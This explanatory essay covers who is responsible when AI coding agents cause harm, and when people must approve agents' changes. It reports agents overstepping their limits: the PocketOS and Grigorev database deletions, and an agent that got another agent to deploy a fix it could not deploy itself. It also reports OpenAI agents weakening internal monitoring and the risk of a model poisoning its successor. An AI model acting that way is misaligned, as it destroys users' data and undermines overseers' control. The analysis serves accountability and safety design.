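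Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Daily WTF is right that this doesn't explain why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards, when Crane demanded an explanation, and could have taken the rules from its instructions. The confession is still some evidence that the agent had those rules, which supports Crane's point that written rules are not enough. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

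### Causing, authorising, preventing and paying

Some of the disagreement comes from using "responsible" for four different things.

| Question | Kiro outage | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what caused the harm? | Kiro's deletion of the environment, according to the newspaper's sources | The agent's request, which Railway's system carried out |
| Who authorised the action? | Engineers let Kiro make changes. No report shows that anyone approved the deletion itself. | Nobody asked for a deletion, but PocketOS had created the token that allowed it. |
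| Who could have prevented it? | Whoever set the engineer's permissions or could have required a second approval | PocketOS, Railway and Cursor, each in a different way |
| Who is liable? | Mainly a matter of Amazon's contracts with its customers | Undecided. Crane said that he had contacted lawyers. |

Crane and his critics can both be right. He never gave the agent permission to use the token, as he says, but he could have kept it out of the agent's reach, which is their complaint. The two accounts of the outage can also both be right, because the newspaper's sources describe what caused it and Amazon describes the setting that would have prevented it.

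Responsibility is easier to assign when one person had all the control. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code update a website. A setup mistake on his new laptop led the agent to delete the live system, including years of course data, though he later recovered the data with help from AWS. Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had removed the safety checks himself by letting it both plan and execute the changes.

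### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described this problem in government and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Two common solutions are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole organisation. Thompson thought both could let individuals escape judgment, so he proposed assessing each person separately. In his view, a person is responsible to the extent that their act or omission helped to cause the outcome, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance that was not itself negligent.

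On this test, blaming PocketOS doesn't clear Railway. Crane has a partial excuse, because he didn't know how much the token could do and Railway gave him no warning. Railway knew its API deleted volumes immediately, so it can't plead ignorance of that.

*The Responsibility Gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. When a machine learns how to behave, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that blaming either of them would then be unjust, so society must give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

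Johnson (2015) replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that a responsibility gap would come from human choices about who must answer for these systems, not from the complexity of the technology. Her reply fits both incidents better than Matthias's argument does. Nobody could have predicted that an agent would delete that volume on that Friday, but it was easy to foresee that an agent with access to production might destroy something. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages there were "small but entirely foreseeable".

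Matthias's argument is stronger when people have taken sensible precautions and an agent gets round them in a way they had little reason to expect. Anthropic's incident-response agent came closer to this situation when it asked another agent to push a fix that it could not deploy itself. But a company that knows about such a route can no longer claim to be surprised when an agent uses it.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes between having no one to blame and having no one who can explain what happened. At PocketOS, the lack of an explanation is the more serious gap, because several parties could have prevented the deletion but none can say with confidence why the agent chose it.

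### The person nearest the machine

Sometimes the blame falls on a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A control panel light went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators misread the situation, and much of the blame still fell on them.

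Suppose Ana has to approve 300 agent-made changes a day. If she does nothing else for eight hours, she has 96 seconds for each. If reading one properly takes ten minutes, she can read 48, and the other 252 will reach users with her approval but without a proper reading. If her employer set that pace and she can't slow it down, she is a moral crumple zone, the obvious person to blame when one of the 252 fails, although she never had time to judge it.

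The sign-off rule reported at Amazon could have put senior engineers in this position, depending on how many changes each had to sign off on and how much time they had for it. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

But a heavy workload doesn't excuse every approver. Thompson's exception for compulsion applies to Ana if she would lose her job for holding up the queue, but not if she could have asked for fewer changes and chose to click through them instead.

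Defenders of named approvers reply that people take more care when they expect to answer for the result. If nobody's name is on a change, everyone can assume that somebody else checked it. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides some experimental support. Students in a simulated flight task relied uncritically on an automated aid less often when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. However, the students could check the aid against other instruments. Accountability may help Ana use her 96 seconds better, but she would still need ten minutes.

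A company should therefore name an owner who has the power to reduce an agent's permissions, slow the queue or stop automatic releases. In this example, that is probably the manager who set the target of 300. It is fair to hold Ana responsible for the changes she had time to examine.

### Can a company blame its software?

An injured person who goes to court usually wants compensation, which software can't pay. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case in which a company tried to deny responsibility for its own AI system. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement discounts. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

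Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, so the tribunal awarded the passenger, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

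This was a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information given to a customer, not a change to a live system. But the reasoning probably extends to deployments, because a company chooses to let an agent release its software just as Air Canada chose to put a chatbot on its website.

Under AB 316, a broader California law in effect since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that someone else shares the fault, so the companies in a case like PocketOS could still blame each other.

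### Why an agent is not an employee

Employment law looks like a natural model. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This often applies even when the employee does the assigned job in a forbidden way. If the Cursor agent had been a PocketOS employee, the deletion would probably have counted as part of its work, because it was trying to finish its assigned task.

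An AI agent is not comparable to an employee here, because an employer takes on liability for a wrong that the employee committed. Software has no legal duties, so it can't be negligent, and there is no wrong for the employer to take on. The injured person has to show that a human or the company itself was careless, or persuade a court to treat the agent's conduct as if it were an employee's. The employer is also harder to identify when one company gives the instructions, another supplies the tool and a third trains the model.

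Agency law, under which one person can act for another, has similar problems. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, because a program can't legally be an agent. A company can also be bound by someone who only appeared to have its authority, if the other party reasonably believed that the person had it. That test is hard to apply to Railway's server, which accepted a valid token but had no beliefs about authority.

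Contracts fill some of these gaps. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, which would help Cursor defend against a claim by PocketOS. But the rental firms may never have agreed to those terms, so they would normally claim first against PocketOS under their own contracts with it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

In cases covered by the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet.

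Under its Article 2, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (Mondaq, *The New Product Liability Directive*). That date still stood on 4 December, although Ireland had not yet published a draft law to implement the directive (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). About two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished their national laws (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

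Suppose an agent approves and releases an update to a photo-storage service, and the update destroys a family's pictures. If the service lacked the safety the family was entitled to expect, they could claim the cost of restoring the pictures, whether or not a person had reviewed the update. The company couldn't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the family signed up, because the directive removes that defence for updates under the manufacturer's control. A court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its approval logs, and could presume that the product was defective if the company refused.

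An older service may also come under the new rules if its maker substantially modifies or updates it after the date, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. This possibility matters to a company whose agents release changes every day.

The directive wouldn't help most of the people affected by the two incidents. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or data used for business. The rental firms are businesses, and a traveller who found no booking probably lost only time and money. A customer who missed a payment because of Ana's reversed dates probably couldn't claim either, for the same reason as the traveller.

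The maker of the coding agent may fall outside the directive too. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes liability for the manufacturer of a defective component, but an agent that wrote some of the code is not obviously a component of the finished product. National law still applies to claims based on fault. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). The UK's Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products as well, but its consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the law has not changed yet.

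### What no court has decided

No court appears to have ruled on harm from a change that agents wrote, approved and released without human review. The main open question is whether review by another agent can count as reasonable care. A company could point to the defects its reviewing agents catch and to similar practice at other companies. The injured person could reply that the reviewing agent ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the change, and that the company had never measured what both miss.

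A court may also have to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a trading program made deals at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at an exchange. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known, because the program was deterministic and could only do what he had written. That approach is hard to apply to a coding agent, since neither the user nor the model's developer chose its particular action in advance.

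Courts have also not settled how to divide a loss between the user, the maker of the coding tool, the model's developer and the cloud provider, or whether someone in Ana's position is personally negligent when she approves a change she had no time to read. A customer would usually sue Ana's employer anyway, because it is normally liable for her negligence at work and has more money. She is therefore more likely to be blamed in an internal review or a decision about her job than in court, and there the company that set her workload also judges her conduct.

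## When should a person have to approve, and when may agents decide alone?

Ana's 300 approvals a day are 1% of the 30,000 changes a day that Anthropic was merging by September. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each change, the work would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight hours each. At the merge rate that GitLab reports for May, 52 people could have reviewed every change.

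Other companies are a long way from this. Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring live software, says that merges to its main repository on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. At ten minutes per merge, reviewing 74 would take a little over 12 hours, so a dozen engineers could read everything in about an hour each per day. A company that wants to automate approvals because Anthropic did should first check whether it has more changes than its engineers can review.

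### What happens to review when output grows

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer had doubled by the tenth month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

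The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Applying the human shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where people's attention went:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
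| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that people commented on grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Almost all the additional changes were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person. Some of the silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but most of the additional ones probably did not.

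Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of pull requests. This is only weak evidence that teams can safely rely less on human review, because a revert happens only when somebody notices a failure and chooses to undo the change. Reversed dates in a spreadsheet could go unnoticed for months, and an engineer might then correct them with a new change instead of a revert. The study couldn't match bug fixes to the code they repaired.

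In public projects, recorded human review is less common still. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular GitHub projects, and visible human participation on only 15.9%. People don't seem to neglect agents' work in particular, since in projects that received changes from both agents and people, they took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of other people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on people's changes.

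Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it, so their 61% can't be compared with He and colleagues' figures. A maintainer may also read a change without leaving a record.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agent-generated code. A log of what the agents did could partly substitute for that review, but only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

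The survey also asked about actions that may leave no trace in the code, such as running a command or reading a file of passwords. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too fast. The percentages are therefore rough, but they suggest that a team can't assume an engineer who reads code carefully will also be careful about a request to change production.

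### The case for a person approving every change

An agent makes choices that nobody asked it to make. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that, while adding a feature, decides how long to keep users' data, whether to write personal details to a log, and whether a screen reader can handle the new page. These look like technical details, but if the agent sets the data to be kept for ten years and no person reads the change, nobody at the company has chosen that period, and perhaps nobody knows about it.

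Requiring a person to approve every change also avoids having to guess which changes matter. It gives every change an owner who can explain it later, and it keeps at least some people familiar with the system. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. This is consistent with code growing faster than anyone's understanding of it, although the survey can't establish the cause.

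On this view, the 5,000 hours are no objection, because people need that time to understand a system that changes 30,000 times a day, and a company that finds it too much can merge fewer changes. This answer deserves serious consideration, because a company doesn't have to release every change that an agent can write.

Requiring a person to approve everything works only if the company limits the volume of work to review. Cheong and colleagues advise teams to keep agents' pull requests small enough to review, which makes each one easier to understand but doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. At the company that He and colleagues studied, volume tripled and reviewers responded with silent approvals. Without a limit on volume, the rule will probably produce more silent approvals.

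### The case for letting risk decide

If a team can read only some changes carefully, it should choose those where a mistake would do the most damage. Half of the developers surveyed already required additional human review for high-risk changes, and 65% wanted an agent to check in before it touched critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Anthropic sorts its code into tiers by risk. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that people reviewed every change at first, then stopped reviewing changes to certain files once the AI reviewer appeared to catch every problem in them. When a pull request causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases for the AI reviewer, so they will notice if a later version misses the same fault. A code owner must still approve changes to the core of the product.

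GitHub built a similar choice into its September release. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but the assessment doesn't affect merging. If administrators let Copilot's approvals count towards merging, a new commit cancels its approval just as it would cancel a person's. An enterprise owner can forbid such approvals throughout the enterprise, an organisation can allow them for selected repositories, and a repository's administrators can limit them to certain file paths, so a cautious team could start with one folder.

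The most favourable results come from Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. According to Clinton, its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35%. If both figures cover the same period, downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. That is a good result for the company's whole process, but it is weak evidence about the automatically approved changes, because the other 81% were not approved that way and better tests or faster rollbacks could account for the improvement. It would be more useful to compare how often automatically approved changes later caused an incident with how often human-approved changes of similar risk did.

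### The case for replacing human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should inspect almost all changes and that mandatory human review has become a waste. He starts from the four purposes that earlier research found for code review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. An agent can search for defects using the tests, history and documentation. It can also apply a style consistently and write an explanation of each change for anyone who wants one.

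His second argument is against the compromise in which agents write code and people approve it. Agent-written code tends to look right even when it is wrong, so a person who reads only the diff will struggle to find the fault. As volume grows, the review queue gets longer and reviewers spend less time on each change. Approval then delays the work without providing real assurance. He and colleagues found a rise in silent approvals, which fits this prediction well.

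Monperrus also claims that the balance of cost and benefit has already shifted against human review, since developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their time on it while agents leave fewer defects for them to find. His case is weaker here because he offers no new data, and much of his evidence is that agents can fix known issues in public software, which is a different skill from noticing an unknown fault in someone else's change. He calls agent reviews instantaneous, but those by Anthropic's product take about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 each. A ten-minute review by an engineer who costs $100 an hour comes to about $17. At those prices, 30,000 reviews a day would cost $450,000 to $750,000 if agents did them, and $500,000 if engineers spent 5,000 hours on them. Agent prices will probably fall, and small changes cost less than average to review. For now, the clearest advantage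 of agents is that a company can run thousands of them at once, whereas it can't hire 600 human reviewers by next month.

Monperrus cites research at Microsoft which concluded that human reviews mostly don't find deep bugs and are valuable mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. This creates another difficulty for his argument, because if the research is right, a better bug-finder replaces the least valuable part of review. He accepts that teams would lose some informal conversation and suggests making up for it with pair programming and mentoring, which also take time.

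To catch faults that an agent misses, he proposes requiring several independent reviewers to agree. But different models' errors overlap too much for a team to assume that its reviewers are independent.

Monperrus would still keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result. In practice this is a system of risk tiers with a very large lowest-risk tier. He differs from the defenders of tiers mainly on the default. He would let agents approve a change unless there is a reason to involve a person, while a more cautious team would require human approval until it had evidence about that kind of change.

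### What changed at Anthropic between March and August

When Anthropic launched its review product in March, it said the product would not approve pull requests and that approval was "still a human call". In August, Clinton described automated approvals, of which people check only a sample, and wrote that Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code.

The first statement was about a product for customers and the second, within five months, was about Anthropic's own engineering, so this is less of a reversal than it looks. Between the two, in early July, Cat Wu said that AI review now fully covered changes to the "outer layers" of Claude Code, after a process of more than six months. That process must have begun by about the start of the year, before the March announcement, so Anthropic was probably already working towards automated approval of its own code when it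 told customers that approval was for people.

By the summer, Anthropic no longer required a person to review every change. It has not published the date of the first automated approval, the files involved, or the share of merges that no person reviews. Practice varies between teams, since people still review the intent of every change to Scion, Anthropic's source control system.

Cat Wu's standard for removing people from review was that the AI reviewer caught "100% of the issues" in a set of files. The strength of that evidence depends on how many issues there were. If the reviewer caught all of 30 known issues, the team can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about one in ten. With 300, the limit would be about one in a hundred. Both figures count only issues that somebody found. Once people stop reading those files, the team can no longer compare their findings with the AI's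 to discover what it missed, so it should keep having people review a random sample without seeing the agent's report.

### Can a hurried approval count as control?

Cheong and colleagues ask whether approving a large agent-written pull request amounts to meaningful human control, an idea from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Roughly, it requires that the system respond to the relevant people's reasons, and that at least one person understand the system well enough to answer for what it does. When Ana spends 96 seconds on a change, she can still stop it if it is plainly wrong, so she partly meets the first condition. She doesn't meet the second if she can't say what the change does.

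Her approval is a reasonable check on intent, because in 96 seconds she may notice that nobody asked for this change, or that a fix for dates also edits the login page. It is a poor check on whether the code is correct, and a company that relies on it should make that limit clear when describing it.

She might do better by reading fewer changes. Suppose six of her 300 changes contain a serious defect, and she catches 10% of defects in a 96-second look and 60% in a ten-minute reading.

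| How Ana spends eight hours | Defects she can expect to catch |
|---|---|
| 96 seconds on each of the 300 changes | 0.6 |
| Ten minutes on each of 48 chosen at random | 0.58 |
| Ten minutes on each of the 48 riskiest, if those contain half the defects | 1.8 |

With these invented but plausible rates, choosing well triples the number of defects she catches, and even choosing badly leaves her almost no worse off. But she no longer quickly checks the intent of the other 252 changes, so another control has to cover them. For example, an agent could compare each change with the original request.

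Whoever sets the policy can also have control. A manager might let agents approve changes to help pages, check samples to learn how often they miss a fault, and be able to withdraw the permission at any time. He arguably has more control over those changes than Ana has over her 300. This argument fails if he has never measured the error rate, because then he has only stopped checking the changes.

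### Can a team classify risk in advance?

Some classes of change are easy to define. According to @IT, Anthropic's in-house review tool can distinguish changes that touch only comments from those that touch sensitive logic. A program can confirm that a comment-only change leaves the working code unchanged, so nobody has to trust an agent's description of the change.

Size is a much worse guide. The change that would have broken authentication for one of Anthropic's services was a single line and looked routine. A rule that lets small changes through would have released it. But the engineer said they would not have caught it, so a rule requiring human approval might have released it too. An AI review stopped it, and that review ran on every change regardless of apparent risk. A change's tier should therefore determine who approves it, and every change should get the automated checks.

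File paths work better, but they can misrepresent how risky a change is. A function that formats dates may sit in a folder of harmless utilities while the payment system depends on it. Clinton explains that Anthropic puts its secure-coding guidelines into instruction files that Claude reads before it writes code. A path rule that treats these files as documentation would let an agent change how all later code gets written without a person's approval. The Claude Code team evidently sees this danger, because the product's system prompt, which is also text, has its own code owner.

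The sign-off rule reported at Amazon would have based approval on the engineer's seniority and whether AI was used, but neither determines how much a faulty payment change can cost.

Someone also has to assign the tiers. If each developer does it, the result depends heavily on the developer, and a login page shouldn't get less scrutiny because the engineer on duty is more relaxed. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in eleven kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%.

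If a model decides instead, its decisions are consistent but may be consistently wrong. In some of Anthropic's security reviews of new projects, for example, Claude rates the risk of a launch, and the team may approve its own project if the rating is low enough. Clinton says the company allowed this only after it had gained confidence in the ratings, but he doesn't say how often they are wrong.

It is safer if people set the minimum tier by path and possible consequences, a program applies it, and a model can only move a change to a higher tier. If the model wrongly raises the tier, a person loses ten minutes. The agent that wrote the change should have no say in its tier. The program should treat a series of related small changes as one, because otherwise an agent could get a risky change through by splitting it into pieces that look harmless.

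### Comparing harm with the cost of review

A simple rule can help to set the tiers. A person should review a change if

p × d × (h × t + L) > c

Here p is the chance that the change still has a serious defect after the automated checks, and d is the chance that a person would catch it. The harm per hour is h, and t is the number of hours until the team notices the problem and reverses the change. L is the harm that reversing the change can't undo, and c is the cost of the review.

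Take c as $17, the ten minutes of an engineer's time from above, and d as 50%. The other figures are invented for illustration.

| Change | p | h × t | L | Expected saving from review | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a help page | 1% | $10 × 5 = $50 | $0 | $0.25 | Agent |
| Speed up the export page | 5% | $500 × 0.5 = $250 | $0 | $6.25 | Agent |
| Change the date format in exported payments | 2% | $200 × 24 = $4,800 | $5,000 | $98 | Person |
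| Delete accounts unused for five years | 0.1% | $0 | $2,000,000 | $1,000 | Person |

The faster export page is the change most likely to fail, but it doesn't need a person's approval because monitoring would detect a slow or broken page and restore the old version within half an hour. The wrong dates would cause no error message, so they would do damage for a day, and some customers would miss payments.

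The rule is least reliable for the last row. If the team believes that only one deletion script in 100,000 is faulty, the expected saving falls to $10 and under the rule an agent may decide alone. But no team has the data to support such a belief. After 1,000 deletions without a failure, it could say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.3%. The expected saving could then be anything from almost nothing to about $3,000, and the rule's answer depends on where in that range it falls.

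The average loss can be a poor guide even when p is correct. An average of $10 is useful to a company that can absorb an occasional $2 million loss, but not to one that the first such loss would bankrupt. The company may also leave out of L the harm to people whose accounts disappear, because it will never have to pay for that harm.

An attacker can also change p. If attackers know that edits to help pages go through without human review, they are more likely to target those pages with hidden instructions. A low failure rate among honest changes is little evidence of how likely such an attack is.

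Finally, the rule can justify dropping a review because it is done badly. If Ana is so rushed that she catches only 5% of defects, the expected saving on the date change falls from $98 to $9.80, and under the rule the team would stop requiring her approval. It would be better to give her more time or to reduce the harm directly. Keeping deleted accounts recoverable for 30 days could bring L close to zero, which would protect customers better than a reviewer who misses half of all defects.

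Irreversible harm should therefore be outside the calculation. If a change could destroy something that the company can't restore, a person should approve it however small p seems, and the team should first look for a way to make it reversible. The remaining changes could follow tiers like these:

| Tier | Examples | Who may approve | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes to comments only | A program | It confirms that the working code is the same. |
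| 2 | Ordinary features that the team can quickly restore | An agent that didn't write the change | Monitoring can detect the likely failures, and people review a random sample. |
| 3 | Login, payments, personal data, agents' instructions | The person who owns that code | The owner has time to read the change and can refuse it. |
| 4 | Permanent deletion, changes to the approval rules | A person who didn't request the change | The team has tested a way to undo it, or has recorded why none exists. |

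A team with Honeycomb's volume could start with almost everything in tier 3 and move a kind of change down only after people and an agent had both reviewed enough examples to compare. Moving it back up should be quicker. If a sample or an incident reveals a serious fault that the agent approved, that kind of change should go back to human approval while the team finds out why. Human approval should also return when the model behind the reviewer changes, until the new model passes tests built from earlier failures.

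## What changes when AI agents build and approve their own successors?

At a company that develops AI, agents may have written the tests that a new reviewing model must pass, the code that trained it, and the monitors that will watch it. A mistake in one of those tests makes later mistakes harder to find, while a mistake in an ordinary feature, such as an export page, leaves the company's tests as good as they were before.

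For example, if an agent that confuses day and month writes date questions to test the next model, its answer key will contain the same error. If developers also train the next model on such questions, that model learns the wrong answers. When it later reviews an answer key with the same error, it finds nothing wrong and approves the key.

Such losses can accumulate. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewing agents catch 80% of the faults in tests and training code, and that the faults they miss lower each new generation's catch rate by a twentieth. After ten generations, the rate would be 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.48. After six generations, a fixed check that catches 60% would already do better, as long as the agents can't alter it. In practice, newer models may be better reviewers, which would work against the decline.

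In October 2026, two OpenAI agents working on routine coding tasks weakened parts of the system that monitors the company's agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. No published evidence so far shows that either agent meant to escape oversight. A model with goals its developer didn't intend could do similar damage on purpose. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a model trying to "poison its successor" inside the company, long before any release.

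### Why an agent can't prove that its successor is right

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an idealised form of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). "Tiling" means that each agent approves a successor much like itself, so the pattern repeats. Their agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action serves its goal. T is a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic.

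The agent now considers building a successor that, like the agent itself, takes an action only if T proves that the action serves the goal. To approve the successor, the agent still has to establish that if T proves an action serves the goal, the action really does.

That looks trivial, since the agent relies on T for everything it does. With □P for "T proves P", it needs T to prove

□P → P

for every claim P on which the successor might act. Löb's theorem rules this out. It says that if T proves □P → P, then T already proves P.

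To see why, suppose that T proves □P → P and that we add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove P. But the enlarged theory is inconsistent exactly when T proves P, so it has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent. The enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves P.

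If T could certify all its own proofs, it would have to certify any proof that 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent theory can therefore certify its own proof of a claim only if it has already proved the claim. Similarly, the agent can approve an action once it has checked that action itself, but it can't approve the successor's judgement in general. *Tiling Agents*, a short reference entry on LessWrong, defines trust as a formal proof that a successor's conclusions will be true, and calls the inability to form such trust the Löbian obstacle.

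A stronger theory can certify a weaker one. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later theory add axioms stating that whatever the previous theory proves is true:

T₃ certifies T₂, T₂ certifies T₁, T₁ certifies T₀

An agent that uses T₃ can build a successor that uses T₂, which can build one that uses T₁, and so on down to T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor on these terms. Starting with T₁₀₀ would allow more generations, but each would still have to reason from weaker axioms than the one before, which is a strange requirement for a series of improvements. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this weakening, but considered them only a partial answer.

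### Trusting a successor one can't predict

An agent that could avoid all this by checking each of its successor's actions in advance would hardly need a successor. *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015), named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, develops this point. An agent can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because it would then already be as smart as the successor. It has to reason about the successor more abstractly, much as a chess club can expect a grandmaster to beat its members without knowing her moves.

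Fallenstein and Soares use formal proof because they consider it the best available model of abstract reasoning, though they say real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

Probabilities offer a way around the obstacle. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and revises them as it computes. One of its properties is a form of self-trust. Leaving out some technical smoothing, it is

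Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p

Here φ is a statement, Pₙ is the probability the algorithm gives it today, and Pₘ is the probability it gives on some later day. Conditional on the later probability being above 90%, today's probability for φ is at least about 90%. The algorithm relies on its later probabilities without proving that they are right.

The result holds only in the long run, so it doesn't establish how much trust is reasonable on a particular day. It also concerns the later beliefs of the same algorithm, whereas a new AI model may have a different design and different goals. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) come closer to addressing goals. They credit Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time.

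None of this shows that a company can't responsibly approve a new model, because real approvals rest on tests, monitoring and estimates of probability, which Löb's theorem doesn't restrict. A person who approves a model has no proof that it is safe either. Fallenstein and Soares's point about prediction applies much better in practice. A reviewer, whether a person or an older model, can't predict everything a more capable successor will do. The reviewer has to rely on tests, so it matters a great deal who wrote them.

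### How much AI research agents already lead

Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code, but writing the code doesn't necessarily mean choosing the research. Anthropic tried to measure who leads the research in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, estimating that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic classes this work as AL4 on its automation scale, meaning that Claude leads it under human supervision.

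Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might rate work generously when another copy of it did the work, or treat an agent's confident report as evidence that the agent was in charge. If different models rated the two months, the change of rater could also explain part of the rise. People could test for both problems by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

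METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has since studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress. It spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Human researchers remained in control. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The 80% is a share of the speed-up, so it can't be compared with the 26%, which is a share of the work.

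The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster too.

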